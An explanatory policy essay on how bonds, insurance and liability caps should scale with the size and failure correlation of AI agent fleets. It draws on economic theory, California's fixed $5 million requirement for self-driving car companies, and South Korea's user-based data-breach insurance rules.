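# How bonds, insurance and liability caps should grow with the size of an AI deployment

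## Why the right amount depends on the number of agents and on whether they fail together

A financial responsibility requirement obliges a firm to show, before or while it operates, that it can pay for harm up to a stated sum. Compulsory motor insurance is the most familiar example, and governments place similar duties on companies that carry hazardous waste, construct buildings or run banks. The sum often depends on an exposure measure, which is something an official can count, such as vehicles, tonnes of cargo or customers. A requirement that rises with this measure is called exposure-based, and one that stays the same whatever the size of the operation is called fixed-sum.

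It is unusually hard to decide how much money should be available to cover harm caused by AI agents. An agent is a program, built on a general-purpose AI model, that takes actions for its user, such as editing code, moving money, changing a database or sending messages. A developer can go from ten thousand agents to a million by running more copies of the same software, so its exposure can grow a hundredfold while its own assets barely change. Because the copies are alike, a flaw in the underlying model, or in an update to it, can affect all of them on the same day. The right amount therefore depends on the number of agents and on how far they tend to fail together. Even a slight tendency to fail together can change that amount by a factor of twenty.

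### Floors, ceilings and limits

A firm can usually meet a requirement by buying insurance, posting a surety bond or self-insuring. An insurer takes a premium and bears the covered losses up to a limit. A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the firm does not. The two look much the same to a victim, but the firm must repay the third party (the surety) whatever it pays out, so a bond works more like a guaranteed loan. The surety is therefore concerned mainly with the firm's credit, while an insurer is concerned mainly with its accidents. A firm self-insures by showing that it has enough assets of its own. This costs a rich company almost nothing, but an accident big enough to produce the claims may also destroy the value of those assets.

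A liability cap limits what a court can make a firm pay, whereas a bond or insurance requirement sets the minimum the firm must be able to pay. Suppose the requirement is $10 million, the cap is $50 million and an accident does $100 million of harm. Victims can count on $10 million and may collect up to $50 million in total if the firm has it, but they bear the other $50 million regardless. Raising the requirement above the cap would achieve nothing, since nobody could claim the extra money.

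Insurance policies usually have two limits. The per-occurrence limit is the most a policy pays for one event, and the aggregate limit is the most it pays for all events in the policy period. The difference is a detail for most businesses, but it can decide the size of the payout for a fleet of identical agents. Suppose a policy has limits of $5 million per occurrence and $20 million in aggregate, and a faulty update leads 1,000 agents to cause $1 million of damage each, or $1 billion in total. If the update counts as one occurrence under the contract, the insurer pays $5 million. If each agent's mistake counts as a separate occurrence, the insurer pays the first twenty claims in full and then stops at $20 million.

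### The firm that cannot pay

The standard economic argument for requiring proof of funds in advance, rather than letting victims sue afterwards, comes from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. It treats a liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets, because it has nothing further to lose.

Suppose a firm with $10 million of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm's expected bill is only $100,000, because a court can take no more than its $10 million. The firm will therefore go ahead with a product that earns it $300,000 a year, even though the expected harm is more than three times that. It will also skip $80,000 of testing that would halve the chance of the accident, because the testing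 would cut its own expected bill by only $50,000 a year, even though it would cut the expected harm by $500,000.

Those figures assume strict liability, under which the firm owes damages whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule the firm owes nothing if it took due care, and Shavell showed that this reduces the problem. If courts count the $80,000 of testing as due care, testing eliminates the firm's expected bill of $100,000, so the firm will test. With assets of $5 million instead of $10 million, the expected bill falls to $50,000 and the firm goes back to skipping the tests. A negligence rule also doesn't address whether the firm should be in the business at all, because a careful firm does not pay for the accidents that still happen.

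The firm is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for full cover would be $1 million, and nine-tenths of that would go toward covering losses the firm would never have paid itself. In Shavell's model, a firm that is indifferent to risk buys no cover, and a firm that dislikes risk buys it only when its assets exceed a certain threshold.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) applies the argument to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage done by Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Probably no developer could pay that much alone, so for an accident on that scale even a very rich company is in the same position as the firm with $10 million.

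### What a requirement can and cannot fix

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compared two remedies. A pure asset rule bars anyone whose assets fall below a set amount from engaging in the activity. The other rule, which is closer to most of the statutes he examined, lets a party reach the required sum with assets and insurance together.

The best asset floor is lower than the full harm. If the harm would be $100 million, a floor of that amount would exclude a firm with $99 million, even though such a firm has almost the right incentive to take care and may do more good than expected harm. Lowering the floor slightly lets these firms operate with very little loss of care. As the floor drops further, the firms it lets in have less reason to be careful, and the best floor is the point where the gain from letting in more firms equals the loss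 from their carelessness. Shavell adds that the best floor is higher where firms can raise more capital, because fewer of them are excluded.

Whether compulsory insurance does better depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's testing. Suppose the $10 million firm must show $100 million in assets and cover combined. It must buy about $90.9 million of cover, for a fair premium of about $909,000, and it keeps $9.1 million of its own money at risk. Its expected yearly cost is now the full $1 million, so it will drop the $300,000 product. If the insurer can observe testing and price it, the $80,000 of testing cuts the firm's expected costs by about $500,000, so the firm tests. Shavell proved that in this case the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset rule.

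If the insurer cannot observe testing, the premium is the same whether or not the firm tests. After the firm pays it, testing protects only the remaining $9.1 million, which makes testing worth about $45,000 to the firm, slightly less than the $50,000 it was worth without insurance. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a firm slightly more careless, and an asset rule may be the better choice. For AI agents, whether insurers can observe testing probably depends on whether they are allowed to inspect test results, permissions and activity logs.

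Shavell also notes that some people cannot afford the premium for full cover even though their activity is worthwhile, which is a reason to set the insurance requirement below the full harm. This reason does not apply to firms that can borrow against future profits, and for them full cover is desirable so long as insurers can observe how much care they take. Shavell adds that requirements tend to do more harm than good when the victims are the firm's own customers, because customers who understand the risk will already pay less for a dangerous product. The case for a requirement is therefore much stronger for an agent that empties a stranger's bank account than for one that wipes its user's database.

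On Shavell's view, the better reason for these rules is that they encourage care before any harm occurs. He doubts the reason many people would give, compensating victims, and cites a survey of the American tort system in which only 42% of what defendants paid reached the victims.

### Five shapes for a requirement

Both articles treat the possible harm as one known number. A company with a growing fleet of agents has no such number, so a rule has to set how the amount changes with the number of agents. The table shows five forms of such a rule, with invented rates chosen so that each gives $5 million for 10,000 agents.

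| Shape | Illustrative rule | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $5 million per company | $5 million | $5 million |
| Stepped | $5 million up to 100,000 agents, $50 million above | $5 million | $50 million |
| Per unit | $500 per agent | $5 million | $500 million |
| Share of volume | 0.1% of the money the agents handle, at $500,000 each | $5 million | $500 million |
| Faster than size | Sum grows with the number of agents to the power 1.5 | $5 million | $5 billion |

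California requires a flat $5 million from each company testing self-driving cars, regardless of how many cars it tests. A requirement that rises in steps is easy to administer but gives operators a reason to stay just below a threshold, for example at 99,999 agents. A requirement set as a share of volume produces the same amount as a per-agent rule when all agents are equally busy, and a more suitable amount when a few agents handle most of the money. The amounts under the five rules differ by a factor of a thousand in the last column, so it is important to choose a rule that tracks the risk.

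### Adding up a fleet

Cummins (2005), in *Should the Government Provide Insurance for Catastrophes?*, sets out the usual reasoning about how much capital an insurer must hold. Premiums cover the expected loss, and the insurer needs enough capital to cover losses above that while keeping the chance of running out below some chosen level. If total losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), that capital is a fixed multiple z of their standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary around their average.

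Apply this to n agents. Each has a mean yearly loss m and a standard deviation s, and any two have a correlation r, which is 0 if their losses are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The expected total is nm. The variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) has two parts. Each agent contributes s², which gives ns². Each ordered pair of different agents contributes rs², and there are n(n − 1) such pairs. Taking the square root, multiplying by z and adding the expected loss gives the sum the company should be able to pay:

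nm + zs√(n + n(n − 1)r)

If each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a $1 million loss, m is $100 and s is about $10,000. For 99.5% confidence that the money will last the year, z is 2.576.

| Agents | Sum if independent (r = 0) | Per agent | Sum if r = 0.01 | Per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $3.6 million | $358 | $26.9 million | $2,689 |
| 100,000 | $18.1 million | $181 | $268 million | $2,677 |
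| 1,000,000 | $126 million | $126 | $2.68 billion | $2,676 |

When agents fail independently, the total still rises with the size of the fleet, but the buffer per agent, zs/√n, shrinks. A fleet 100 times larger needs a tenth of the buffer per agent. At a million agents, the company holds $26 per agent on top of the $100 it expects to lose on each. Cummins gives private car insurance as a real market of this kind, where large insurers can charge little more than the expected loss.

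A correlation of 0.01 between agents takes most of that away. The effect is negligible for any two agents, but a million agents form about a trillion ordered pairs, which together account for almost all of the variance. The sum per agent can never drop below m + zs√r, which is $2,676 here, and it is almost at that level with 10,000 agents. Among a million agents, even a correlation of one in a million doubles the variance compared with independent agents.

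The formula also helps choose among the five shapes. If agents fail independently, a per-unit charge is too high for large fleets. A rate of $358 per agent is right for 10,000 agents, but it comes to $358 million for a million agents, when the company needs only $126 million. For correlated agents, a per-unit charge is about right at every fleet size in the table. A flat $5 million is enough for 10,000 independent agents, but it covers only 4% of what a million independent agents need and less than 0.2% of what a million correlated agents need. A sum that grows faster than the fleet makes sense if correlation rises as the fleet grows, for instance because a company moves its agents from several models onto one. Going from 10,000 independent agents to a million with r = 0.01 multiplies the fleet by 100 and the required sum by about 750.

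### When one cause produces all the claims

The bell curve is a convenience, as Cummins acknowledges. It describes totals made up of many small, separate contributions, so the formula is fairly accurate when the agents are independent. For 10,000 independent agents, it gives $3.6 million, while an exact count of the possible losses gives $4 million. The formula can be badly wrong when agents share a fault, because that fault makes a single large contribution to the total.

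The million agents might share a hidden flaw that surfaces once a century on average. In the year it surfaces, one agent in a hundred would cause a $1 million loss, and there would be no losses in other years. Each agent would still have a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a loss, so m and s are unchanged, and the correlation, at 0.0099, is almost unchanged. The formula again gives about $2.7 billion. But the bad year would cost about $10 billion, and its probability is 1%, twice what a 99.5% standard allows, so the formula understates the amount needed almost fourfold.

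Now suppose the flaw surfaces only once in a thousand years and then hits about 3.2% of the agents, with enough unrelated losses in the background to keep m, s and r the same. The bad year now costs about $32 billion. A strict 99.5% standard does not require the company to cover that year, because its 0.1% probability is below the 0.5% cutoff, and the company would pass with roughly $90 million. Three fleets with the same average, spread and correlation therefore call for $2.7 billion, $10 billion or $90 million, depending on how the correlation arises, so a regulator cannot set the sum from r alone.

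Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a paper chiefly about pricing cover from agents' activity logs, prove a result that fits this situation. Their unit is the episode, one task that an agent carries out for one customer. With probability q a common shock strikes every episode. The mean claim is μ₁ if the shock comes and μ₀ if it does not, and given either state the claims are independent. As an insurer pools more and more episodes, the variance of the average claim approaches

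q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The formula does not include the number of episodes. Pooling averages away the bad luck specific to each episode but leaves the uncertainty they all share about whether the shock will happen. In the once-a-century case, with agents in place of episodes, q is 0.01, μ₁ is $10,000 and μ₀ is zero. The standard deviation of the average loss then settles at $995 per agent, however many agents there are.

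The second half of the result is that if the money available per episode stays below μ₁ by any fixed margin, a large enough pool will run out with probability at least q. For the million agents, the threshold is $10,000 each. A fund of $2,676 per agent runs out every time the flaw surfaces, exactly as often as a fund of $126. The larger fund pays victims about $2.7 billion of their $10 billion, against $126 million, but it is no less likely to become insolvent. Adding more money doesn't lower that risk until the fund comes close to the full cost of the shock. Xu and colleagues conclude that better pricing of individual tasks has to be combined with policy limits, exclusions, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or a public backstop for the shared layer.

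Every loss in these examples is $1 million, but real losses vary. Some kinds have fat tails, meaning the chance of a loss falls only slowly as its size increases. Jaffee warns in *Commentary*, a response to Cummins, that diversification may then fail altogether, because half of one such risk plus half of another can be more dangerous than the whole of either. If losses from AI agents are of this type, even the column for independent agents is too optimistic.

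Replacing the 99.5% line with expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst slice of outcomes, is a way to account for rare shocks. For the once-in-a-thousand-years flaw, the average loss over the worst half-percent of years is about $6.4 billion, compared with $90 million at the 99.5% line. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, use this measure in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They show that when agents share a foundation model (the large general-purpose model underneath them), part of the expected shortfall per agent remains however large the fleet grows. Their numbers are illustrative, and they describe fitting the theory to real deployments as its central open problem. The correlation of 0.01 used above is also an assumed value, not a measured one.

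Nagaraj and Lee also consider how agents react to one another. If each agent passes on a share λ of its peers' average behaviour, a common shock grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), so a λ of one half doubles it. Even agents built on entirely different models can fail together if they defer to each other more in times of stress. Nagaraj and Lee present this rise in deference as a conjecture, which nobody had yet tested. In an experiment they review, by Hansen and Lee, language models followed the crowd less than financial professionals had, but began to follow it when instructed to maximise profit. If deference does rise under stress, an exposure measure that counts the agents on each model will miss part of the risk. Nagaraj and Lee suggest splitting a fleet into groups that do not interact, but this works only to the extent that the groups face separate conditions, and a market-wide disturbance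 would reach all of them.

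## Self-driving cars and delivery robots: one sum per company, against sums counted by vehicle, weight or seat

California has set the same $5 million requirement for every company that tests self-driving cars since 2014, when each test car had a person in the driving seat. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, now has more than 2,000 cars in the state with nobody in that seat. California's experience therefore gives some idea of how well a fixed sum works as a fleet grows, and whether counting vehicles, miles, weight or seats would work better.

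### What a company has to show

The $5 million comes from the 2012 statute that first allowed the tests. The statute, available on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, requires a manufacturer to obtain insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance for that amount before testing starts. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) administers the rule. Because the figure is in the statute, raising it would probably take a new law.

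A company that chooses a bond gets $5 million of cover in total, however many accidents it has. California Code of Regulations' *Section 227.10* (2024) makes the surety liable if the manufacturer fails to pay a final judgment for injury, death or property damage. The standard form, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Surety Bond* (2020), limits the surety's liability for "all claims whatsoever" to the same $5 million. If two crashes each led to a $4 million judgment and the company could pay neither, the surety would owe $5 million of the $8 million. The bond runs continuously, and nothing in the form restores the full amount each year.

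Self-insurance is easier for an established company. *Section 227.12* (2024) of the California Code of Regulations requires it to submit audited accounts showing a net worth of at least $5 million for the previous three years, and to have no unpaid judgments from a collision. Net worth is assets minus debts, and the assets may include buildings, patents and the test cars themselves. An accident can destroy such assets. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that it had misrepresented the crash, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. General Motors could still pay Cruise's debts, but an independent company in that position might have had little left to pay its victims.

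A company needs a second permit to offer rides to the paying public. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a bond for this permit to meet the same requirements as a testing bond, and the company must provide this proof in addition to its proof for testing. A company that uses bonds for both would therefore have $10 million in bonds. Each vehicle's owner must also have the ordinary motor insurance that California requires of any owner. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech notes that the DMV's latest regulations do not change the separate requirements that the state's utilities commission sets for robotaxi companies. Victims may therefore have other money to draw on, but the DMV's requirement is a fixed amount for each permit.

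### Heavier trucks, smaller fleets and the same $5 million

The California DMV rewrote its regulations in April 2026 but kept the required sum at $5 million. The financial clause in its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* is almost word for word the one in California Code of Regulations' *Section 227.04* (2024), which dates from 2014. The state had previously banned self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. It now allows heavy goods trucks, and a company testing them needs the same $5 million as one testing small cars.

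Weight matters elsewhere in the regulations. Before testing without a driver, a company must test with one for 10,000 miles if the vehicle is low-speed (a top speed of 25 miles an hour or less), 50,000 if it is an ordinary car and 500,000 if it is a heavy truck, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The DMV evidently thinks a truck can do more damage than a car, since it requires ten times as many test miles. Yet a company with one slow delivery robot must show the same amount of money as a company with a hundred heavy trucks.

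The DMV handles the worst truck accidents mainly by banning the loads that could cause them. Self-driving trucks still may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads, and vehicles that carry passengers may weigh no more than about 14,000 pounds and hold no more than 15 people. These rules reduce the largest possible loss from a single crash, which makes a modest sum easier to justify, but they don't limit how many crashes one software fault could cause.

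The regulations also let the DMV reduce the size of a fleet. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it was reluctant to do. When Cruise's cars repeatedly blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among the department's new powers.

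A fleet limit can partly replace a larger bond, because fewer cars means fewer accidents and less damage from any shared fault. But the DMV has to notice a problem before it acts, whereas a sum that rose with the fleet would make the company consider the risk each time it added cars. A smaller fleet can also still have a bad crash, and Cruise had already agreed to cut its fleet when the accident that ended its service happened.

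### Dividing the sum by the fleet

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. California's rule concerns only the cars on its roads. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and dozens in San Diego. That makes at least 2,100 in California, about 55% of the national fleet at the time.

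| Cars in California | $5 million divided by the number of cars |
|---|---|
| 10, a small test fleet | $500,000 |
| 2,100, Waymo in September 2026 | about $2,400 |
| 11,000, Waymo at the end of 2027 if California keeps its 55% share | about $450 |

A company with both permits and two bonds would have twice these amounts. Either way, the amount per car is more than 99% lower in the second row than in the first.

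This fall is partly harmless, since a larger fleet needs less money per car when its cars fail independently. The correlation formula from the previous section gives a rough range. If $5 million is right for ten cars, which nobody has shown, a fleet 210 times larger needs between 14.5 and 210 times as much, depending on how far the cars fail together and how much of the loss is predictable. Waymo's California fleet of 2,100 cars would then need between about $72 million and $1.05 billion, so $5 million would be too little.

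So far, a separate $5 million for each company may well have been enough to cover most crashes that happen one at a time. The California State Assembly's briefing counts 218 injury crashes and two deaths in the reports that self-driving car companies have made to the federal safety regulator since 2021. It classes 183 of those crashes as minor and seven as serious. These figures cover every company and every state.

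### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars began stopping in the road. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive and demanded that the cars leave the streets. Waymo has since updated its software to better handle signals that have lost power.

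Waymo did not cause the fault, but its cars all reacted to the dark signals in much the same way. Human drivers would have reacted less uniformly, with some driving on cautiously and others pulling over. California wrote its $5 million rule for cars with a human driver on board. Driverless cars depend on a shared group of remote staff, who are likely to be busiest when every car needs help. The harm from each stalled car may therefore rise with the number of stalled cars, because each one waits longer for help and blocks the way for others. If so, the total loss from an event like this grows faster than the fleet.

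The $5 million bond divided among 1,593 stops comes to about $3,140 each, which would be plenty for a delayed commuter but far too little for a patient whose ambulance could not get through. The bond would probably have paid nothing in either case, because it covers judgments for injury, death or property damage in a motor vehicle accident, and a stopped car may cause serious losses without an accident. A bond a hundred times larger would not have changed this. The size of a requirement matters only if it covers the kind of harm the fleet causes. This is likely to be a bigger difficulty for AI agents, which can lose people's money or data without physical contact.

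The new regulations deal with the power cut through operating rules. Companies must answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. They must also report each time a driverless car gets stuck and needs a person to move it, and state whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time. Over a few years, these reports should give California data on how often cars in a fleet fail together, which would help in setting a sum.

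### One fault in every car

In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could not reliably recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported that all the recalled cars had the fault (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into work zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It was Waymo's fourth recall in 28 months, by WFTV's count (*Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue*, 2026).

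Hale (2026) reported in November, in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, on a recall for the same kind of failure, after Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways because it had no final fix.

Eleven entries among 4,488 cars is about one for every 400. All the cars shared the fault, but very few met the conditions that triggered it, so a regulator who counted the cars with a defect would greatly overestimate the loss. Even so, if all 11 entries had happened in California and each had led to a $1 million crash, losses would have been $11 million, more than twice the $5 million. At the same rate, a fleet of 20,000 cars would have about 49 entries and $49 million in losses.

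An earlier recall, by the self-driving car company Pony.ai, covered three vehicles. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. A tiny rounding error had caused the software to register the car as being in the wrong place, and the driving system shut down. Waymo's fault was in about 1,500 times as many vehicles, but California's rule requires the same amount from each company.

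How much the loss grows with the fleet depends a lot on how quickly the company reacts. Suppose a fault causes a crash in one car in 10,000 each day. A fleet of 100 cars would have a crash every 100 days on average, and a fleet of 4,000 would have one every two and a half days. If the company takes its cars off the road after the fifth crash, both fleets have five crashes, but the larger one has them sooner. If the company instead needs 30 days to find the cause, however many crashes there are, the small fleet will probably have none and the large one about 12.

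A fixed sum is therefore more reasonable for faults that appear gradually and that a company can stop after a few cases. The freeway fault seems to have been one of these, since Waymo could keep its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix. But in the power cut, hundreds of cars could stop before anyone had time to respond.

### Counting vehicles, miles, weight or seats

Vehicles are the easiest thing to count, and the DMV already counts them to set permit fees. A permit to test with drivers costs $3,600 for up to 10 vehicles, plus $50 for each further group of up to 10, so a company testing 2,100 cars would pay $14,050. The fee rises with the fleet, but the amount the company must prove it can pay for accidents does not. Counting vehicles would still treat a test car that spends most of the week in a garage the same as a busy robotaxi. By Herger's figures, Waymo's cars in the San Francisco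 area give 1.4 million rides a month, or nearly 40 a day per car.

Miles are a better guide to how often a car could hit something. The new regulations require companies to report them for both testing and commercial service, so a charge per mile would need little extra paperwork. But miles are a poor guide to the damage from the power cut, which depended on how many cars were on one city's streets at once. A company could drive the same number of miles in a year with its cars spread over ten cities.

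Weight affects how badly a vehicle can hurt the people it hits, so a sum based on weight would rightly be higher for a loaded truck than for a delivery robot. But it would be the same for a truck on an empty desert road as for one in traffic. Weight also has little to do with the harm from a stalled vehicle, since a small robot can block a lane almost as well as a large van.

A sum based on seats would reflect the number of passengers one crash could injure. This makes sense for a bus, but robotaxis often drive empty. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and carried passengers for only 32.3 million of them. A count of seats also leaves out people outside the vehicle, such as the pedestrian injured in Cruise's most serious accident.

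None of these measures accounts for shared software. For that, a regulator would want to know the largest number of cars that run the same version in the same area at the same time. The DMV has part of this information too, because companies must give it the software version of every car they register for testing. A sum based on this number would reward a company for releasing an update to 100 cars before sending it to 2,000, which is a sensible precaution anyway. But it could also reward a company for relabelling nearly identical versions, and even versions that do differ may contain the same old fault. In either case, the measure would understate the company's risk.

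### The case for a fixed sum

A fixed sum is attractive mainly because it is easy to understand. A company knows what sum it must show before it buys its first car, and an official can check one certificate without arguing about miles or software versions. An exposure-based rule needs regular reports and a way to catch companies that understate their exposure. But California already collects nearly all the figures such a rule would need, so this argument for a fixed sum is weaker there than it might be in a state that collects none.

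Supporters can also point out that a modest sum lets small companies enter the market. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six with a permit to test without one. Many of them might not exist if California had set the sum high enough for a fleet of thousands. The low sum helps small companies, but requiring the same sum from every company puts them at a disadvantage, because a company with three cars must show about $1.7 million per car while Waymo shows about $2,400.

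A rule could protect small companies without giving large ones the same terms. Suppose the state kept the $5 million requirement for the first ten cars and added $50,000 for each additional car, a rate invented here for illustration. The requirement for the company with three cars would not change, while Waymo, with 2,100 cars, would need about $110 million. That is roughly 2% of the $5 billion that Waymo had just borrowed, according to DiMauro.

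Insurance premiums may partly make up for required cover that doesn't grow with the fleet. An insurer will charge more for $5 million of cover on 2,000 cars than on ten, because it is more likely to have to pay. The premium therefore gives a growing company some reason to be careful. But this effect fades as the fleet grows. Once the insurer expects to pay out the whole $5 million, more cars add nothing to its costs, so the company has no reason to expect a higher premium for them. A company that self-insures pays no premium, so it doesn't have this incentive.

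The last argument for the low sum is that victims can claim against a large company's own assets. This is probably true of Waymo today, and it is the best reason for thinking that the low sum has done little harm so far. But a company worth $5 million passes the net-worth test just as one worth $50 billion does, and it may still put thousands of cars on the road if it can lease them or buy them with borrowed money. Borrowing adds as much to a company's debts as to its assets, so the fleet grows while net worth stays the same. A rich parent company might choose to pay its subsidiary's debts, but it does not normally have to.

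Building a large robotaxi fleet takes months and a lot of money. To go from 4,000 robotaxis to 20,000, Waymo needs 16,000 more vehicles, along with depots and staff to look after them, and investors will hesitate to fund the expansion if the company looks likely to fail. A company with a large fleet therefore tends to have some assets. Copying a software agent takes far less money, so the argument that big fleets belong to rich companies is much weaker for AI agents than for robotaxis.

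## South Korea's data-breach insurance: a requirement tied to the number of users

Under South Korea's rule, unlike California's, the sum a firm must be able to pay rises with the number of people it could harm. The rule covers claims from data breaches, which are a hard test for this kind of requirement because a single stolen key can expose all of a company's customers. In the two big Korean breaches of 2025, the required cover came to less than 50 won, or about three US cents, per person affected.

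### Who must insure, and for how much

Article 39-7 of the Personal Information Protection Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Coverage of Liabilities for Damages*, requires firms above a certain size to buy insurance, join a mutual aid scheme or build up reserves to meet claims for damages. The Act's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 1 billion won (about $680,000) in sales the previous year and 10,000 people whose data the firm stores. A firm may combine insurance with reserves as long as together they reach the required minimum.

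Chubb's *개인정보보호배상책임보험(Ⅱ)* (2021), a brochure for one such policy, sets out the minimums:

| People whose data the firm holds | Sales up to 5 billion won | Sales of 5 to 80 billion won | Sales above 80 billion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 50 million won | 100 million won | 200 million won |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 100 million won | 200 million won | 500 million won |
| 1 million or more | 200 million won | 500 million won | 1 billion won |

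In 2021 the duty to insure applied to companies with data on at least 1,000 people and sales of at least 50 million won, and the government has since raised both thresholds. The highest minimum coverage required was still 1 billion won in October 2026, according to *사이버보험 법정기준 10억… 그 이상 가입하는 기업 20%뿐* (김 and 홍, 2026).

The minimum rises much more slowly than the number of people. In the right-hand column, a firm with data on a million people needs only five times as much cover as one with data on 10,000. For the same hundredfold increase, the independent agents in the first section needed about 35 times as much money, and records in one database are far from independent.

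Korean courts have usually awarded about 100,000 won ($68) a person for distress after a large breach, as 안 (2026), in *쿠팡 개인정보 유출 ‘1인당 10만원’ 배상 결정*, reports. For a firm with sales above 80 billion won, the minimum compares with that award as follows:

| People whose data the firm holds | Minimum cover | Cover per person | Share of a 100,000 won award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 million won | 20,000 won | 20% |
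| 100,000 | 500 million won | 5,000 won | 5% |
| 1 million | 1 billion won | 1,000 won | 1% |
| 23 million (SK Telecom) | 1 billion won | 43 won | 0.04% |
| 37.5 million (Coupang) | 1 billion won | 27 won | 0.03% |

The largest sum in the decree, one billion won, would pay for 10,000 awards. The duty to insure starts at 10,000 people, so that sum would be just enough for the smallest firm the decree applies to.

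The minimum is also lower for companies with lower sales, which is harder to defend. A start-up with data on five million people and sales of 4 billion won needs only 200 million won of cover, or 40 won a person. Such a company is less likely than a rich one to be able to pay damages itself, so it needs compulsory cover more, although it may struggle to afford the premiums.

### Coupang and SK Telecom

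A hacker who had access to the authentication signing keys of Coupang, an online retailer, left the company in December 2024. Coupang's systems use these secret codes to confirm that a login is genuine, but the company did not promptly replace them. From April to November 2025 the hacker took customers' names, addresses, order histories and the entry codes to their apartment buildings. Coupang's systems had detected abnormal traffic, but the company recognised the problem only when customers complained about a threatening email, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine*.

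(Re)in Asia's *Coupang data breach exposes Korea's mandatory cyber insurance gap* (2025) reports that Coupang's policy with the insurer Meritz had a limit of $682,000. That is about 1 billion won, the legal minimum. Divided among the 33.7 million accounts in the first official count, it comes to about 30 won each.

In July 2026 a consumer dispute commission proposed that Coupang pay 100,000 won to each of 50 applicants. Those awards would have cost 5 million won, well within the policy's limit. If everyone affected had claimed the same amount, the total would have been about 3.7 trillion won, and the policy would have run out after the first 10,000 people. Coupang rejected the proposal on September 11, according to *개인정보 과징금 10%에 해킹까지 기업은 '사면초가'* (김, 2026).

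Coupang had already given 33.7 million people vouchers worth 50,000 won each in January, with a total face value of almost 1.7 trillion won. It did not tell the commission how many vouchers customers had used.

SK Telecom, a mobile phone company, lost the data of about 23 million users earlier in 2025. It also had the compulsory insurance. If it had only the legal minimum of 1 billion won, its cover would come to about 43 won per user.

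### Ten payouts in five years

So far, the low limits have probably mattered less than the difficulty of making a claim. Policyholders paid 77 billion won in premiums over five years, while insurers made ten payouts totaling less than 200 million won (The Asia Business Daily's *"Personal Information Protection Liability Insurance" Rendered Ineffective*). The average payout was about 20 million won, below the lowest minimum in the decree.

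The Asia Business Daily says this is because victims must prove an actual financial loss, usually in court. That seems too strong, since courts have awarded money for distress. *Issues and Tasks of Personal Information Protection Liability Insurance* lists awards of 100,000 won a person against the retailer Homeplus and the card company KB Kookmin Card after breaches in 2014. It also records that KT, another phone company, owed nothing after a leak of 11.7 million records in 2012. Few people will sue for 100,000 won when they might lose.

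The policies also have gaps. Chubb's standard cover excluded claims from people who lost money through misuse of their leaked card numbers, account numbers or passwords, unless the firm bought an extension. Fraud victims have the clearest proof of loss, so the basic policy may exclude the claims most likely to succeed in court.

Choi Kyungjin, a law professor at Gachon University, would like these claims to work more like car insurance, which usually pays without a lawsuit. The chair of the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, wants firms to carry the burden of proof after a leak (안 and 최, 2026, *개보위원장 "개인신용정보 유출에 무거운 책임감⋯금융·공공기관 중점 조사*). Either change would help victims, but it would also make the insurance limits matter much more. If a tenth of the people in the Coupang breach each claimed 100,000 won, the claims would total about 375 billion won,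 but the policy would cover only 1 billion.

About eight in ten firms subject to the requirement hold only the minimum the law requires, according to 김 and 홍. The number of policyholders fell from 9,275 in 2020 to 7,573 in 2024, although some of those that left may no longer have been subject to the requirement after the thresholds rose. Breach reports from firms and public bodies increased from 163 in 2021 to 307 in 2024.

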